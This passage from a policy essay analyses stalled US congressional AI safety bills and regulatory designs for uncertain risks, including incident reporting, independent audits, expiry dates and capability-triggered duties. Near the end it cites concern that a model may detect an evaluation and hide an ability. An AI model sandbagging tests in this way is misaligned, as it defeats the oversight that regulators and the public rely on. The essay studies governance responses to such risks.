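- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A bill they introduced in 2025 would have made developers submit advanced models to a federal testing program before release.
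- Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

None of the first three had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The window to act before the November elections was already "essentially shut" by September 16 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By September 29, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

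Congress has gone further on AI's electricity costs. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on them as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill that would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Congress can therefore act when a cost shows up on voters' bills. It is harder to pass laws about risks that have not yet hurt many voters, but those are the risks for which a law has to come early.

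The elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January 2027. Hickenlooper and others in the party want AI safeguards, so a law may have become more likely. But sponsors must reintroduce any bills left unfinished when the old Congress ends, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

Presidents can act faster than Congress. Trump's administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models without waiting for a new law, which weakens the claim that a slow Congress leaves the country defenseless. But emergency action requires a president who believes the danger is real and has the legal power to act. It also requires officials to learn of the danger in time, which a reporting law would help with.

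### Rules that suit uncertainty

Collingridge's advice points toward rules that reveal mistakes and are cheap to correct. Four designs do this in different ways:

| Design | What it reveals | What happens if the danger is small | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | What goes wrong, and how often | Companies file few reports | Companies can't report what they don't notice |
| Outside audits | Whether a company's safeguards work | Audits can become shorter and rarer | The auditor may depend on the company |
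| An expiry date | Whether lawmakers still want the rule | The rule lapses | It also lapses if lawmakers are deadlocked |
| Duties triggered by a measured ability | Whether models have reached a dangerous level | The duties never begin | Models may behave differently in tests |

Incident reports are useful under almost any view of the future. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU requires them partly because companies know much more than governments about what their models do. But a reporting law has to cover internal tests, where the July attack began. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue for this in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. They note that the summer's attacks also reached government websites in Australia and the United States, and they cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

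Tens of thousands of reports would not be enough to show whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, an article from the Wharton business school, argue for a standardized and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system would have to count similar events in the same way at every company and measure how much people use AI. If incidents double from 100 to 200 while the number of tasks given to agents rises tenfold, each task has become 80% less likely to go wrong, even though the public faces twice as many incidents. Both the total and the rate per task matter, and at present nobody outside the companies can calculate either.

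A measurement system could also help determine when to stop waiting. People who say the evidence is still too weak could state how many serious incidents, or what rate per million tasks, would change their minds. Cochrane asks supporters of regulation to document a problem, so he has good reason to want records that would show whether one exists. The objection is that measurement can become an excuse for delay, and that no record of small incidents can reliably predict the first catastrophe.

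Independent audits can catch problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. The investigation of the July attack was a poor model of independence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, the investigators worked unpaid, did not see all the relevant files, and used $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Their report was still valuable, but a safety system shouldn't depend on volunteers who rely on the company's resources. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might use a clean audit as a defense in court.

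Expiry dates address the fear that rules will last forever. Suppose the rule in the two-year example ends after a year unless Congress renews it. It is worth 0.5 in the first year and an average of 3.3 in the second if the danger turns out to be high and Congress renews it. The expiring rule is better than a permanent one as long as Congress has at least a 15% chance of renewing it when it should.

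Deadlock is still a serious risk when a law has an expiry date. A federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists ended in July 2023 because one senator blocked a quick vote, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Temporary laws can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date works better if the law also requires a public review beforehand, so that lawmakers have fresh evidence when they vote.

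Triggered duties, which apply only once a model reaches a specified capability, avoid most of the legislative delay. Congress could pass a law now under which a developer must, for example, keep a model offline during tests once it can break into a well-defended network without help. Nobody would have to agree on when such a model will arrive. Someone who expects AI to stay weak should expect the law to burden developers very little, since the duty would never apply.

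In the two-year example, suppose a rule takes effect in the second year only if a test shows that the danger is high. Congress would not need to act again, and the rule would be worth 3.3 if the test made no mistakes. Real tests do make mistakes. If the test missed a real danger 20% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, the rule would be worth about 2.4, which is still better than waiting unless the chance of prompt legislation is above 72%.

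Measurement is again the weak point. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) objects that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". If a model detects signs of an evaluation and hides an ability, a duty triggered by that ability never starts. A threshold based on computing power is harder to evade but goes out of date. Lawmakers could make the duty begin when a model passes either the ability threshold or the computing threshold, or causes a serious incident. This would produce more false alarms, which is acceptable for a duty to isolate a model during tests but much less so for a ban.

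### Where the two sides already agree

Daniel Castro's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, from the Center for Data Innovation, describes two possible alliances in Congress. One would unite progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Castro expects this alliance to favor development pauses, bans on new data centers and broad regulation, including rules on model safety. The other, which he prefers, would unite pragmatists from both parties who want AI to spread quickly and benefit ordinary Americans.

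His account usefully corrects the idea that AI policy divides Republicans from Democrats. But it groups safety rules for models with bans on data centers, and many people want the rules without the bans. The Klobuchar talks don't fit his scheme either, because Cruz was negotiating a safety bill even though he supported the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws and is hardly a populist enemy of the industry.

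Even Castro's pro-innovation agenda includes more federal money for safety research and support for CAISI, the government's testing center. OpenAI, Mike Flynn's industry group, and people who want much stricter rules have asked for similar support. Almost everyone in the dispute therefore wants the government to know more about frontier models. That would cost little and could begin before the dispute over AI's dangers and economic benefits is settled.

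There is also some agreement on outside checks. Amodei and Brad Carson want compulsory audits, David Sacks would accept standards for independent audits, and six companies promised audits in the White House accord. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body, supervised by a federal agency, that stockbrokers must join and fund. It inspects them and can fine or expel them.

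A body like that would give the companies the technical flexibility they want, and its rules would bind them. But it could become too close to the companies that fund it, so the supervising agency's powers would matter a great deal.

Neither side has to choose between safety and competition with China. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argues that the country can have both, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). Hickenlooper wants American AI to be the best in the world and to have basic safeguards, and Vance has said much the same.

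The hardest disagreement is about what should happen after a bad audit result. Under the White House accord, an auditor who finds that a company can't contain its agents reports to the company's board, which decides what to do. Amodei would let the government block the release, and Sacks would leave the company to face a lawsuit if the agents did harm.
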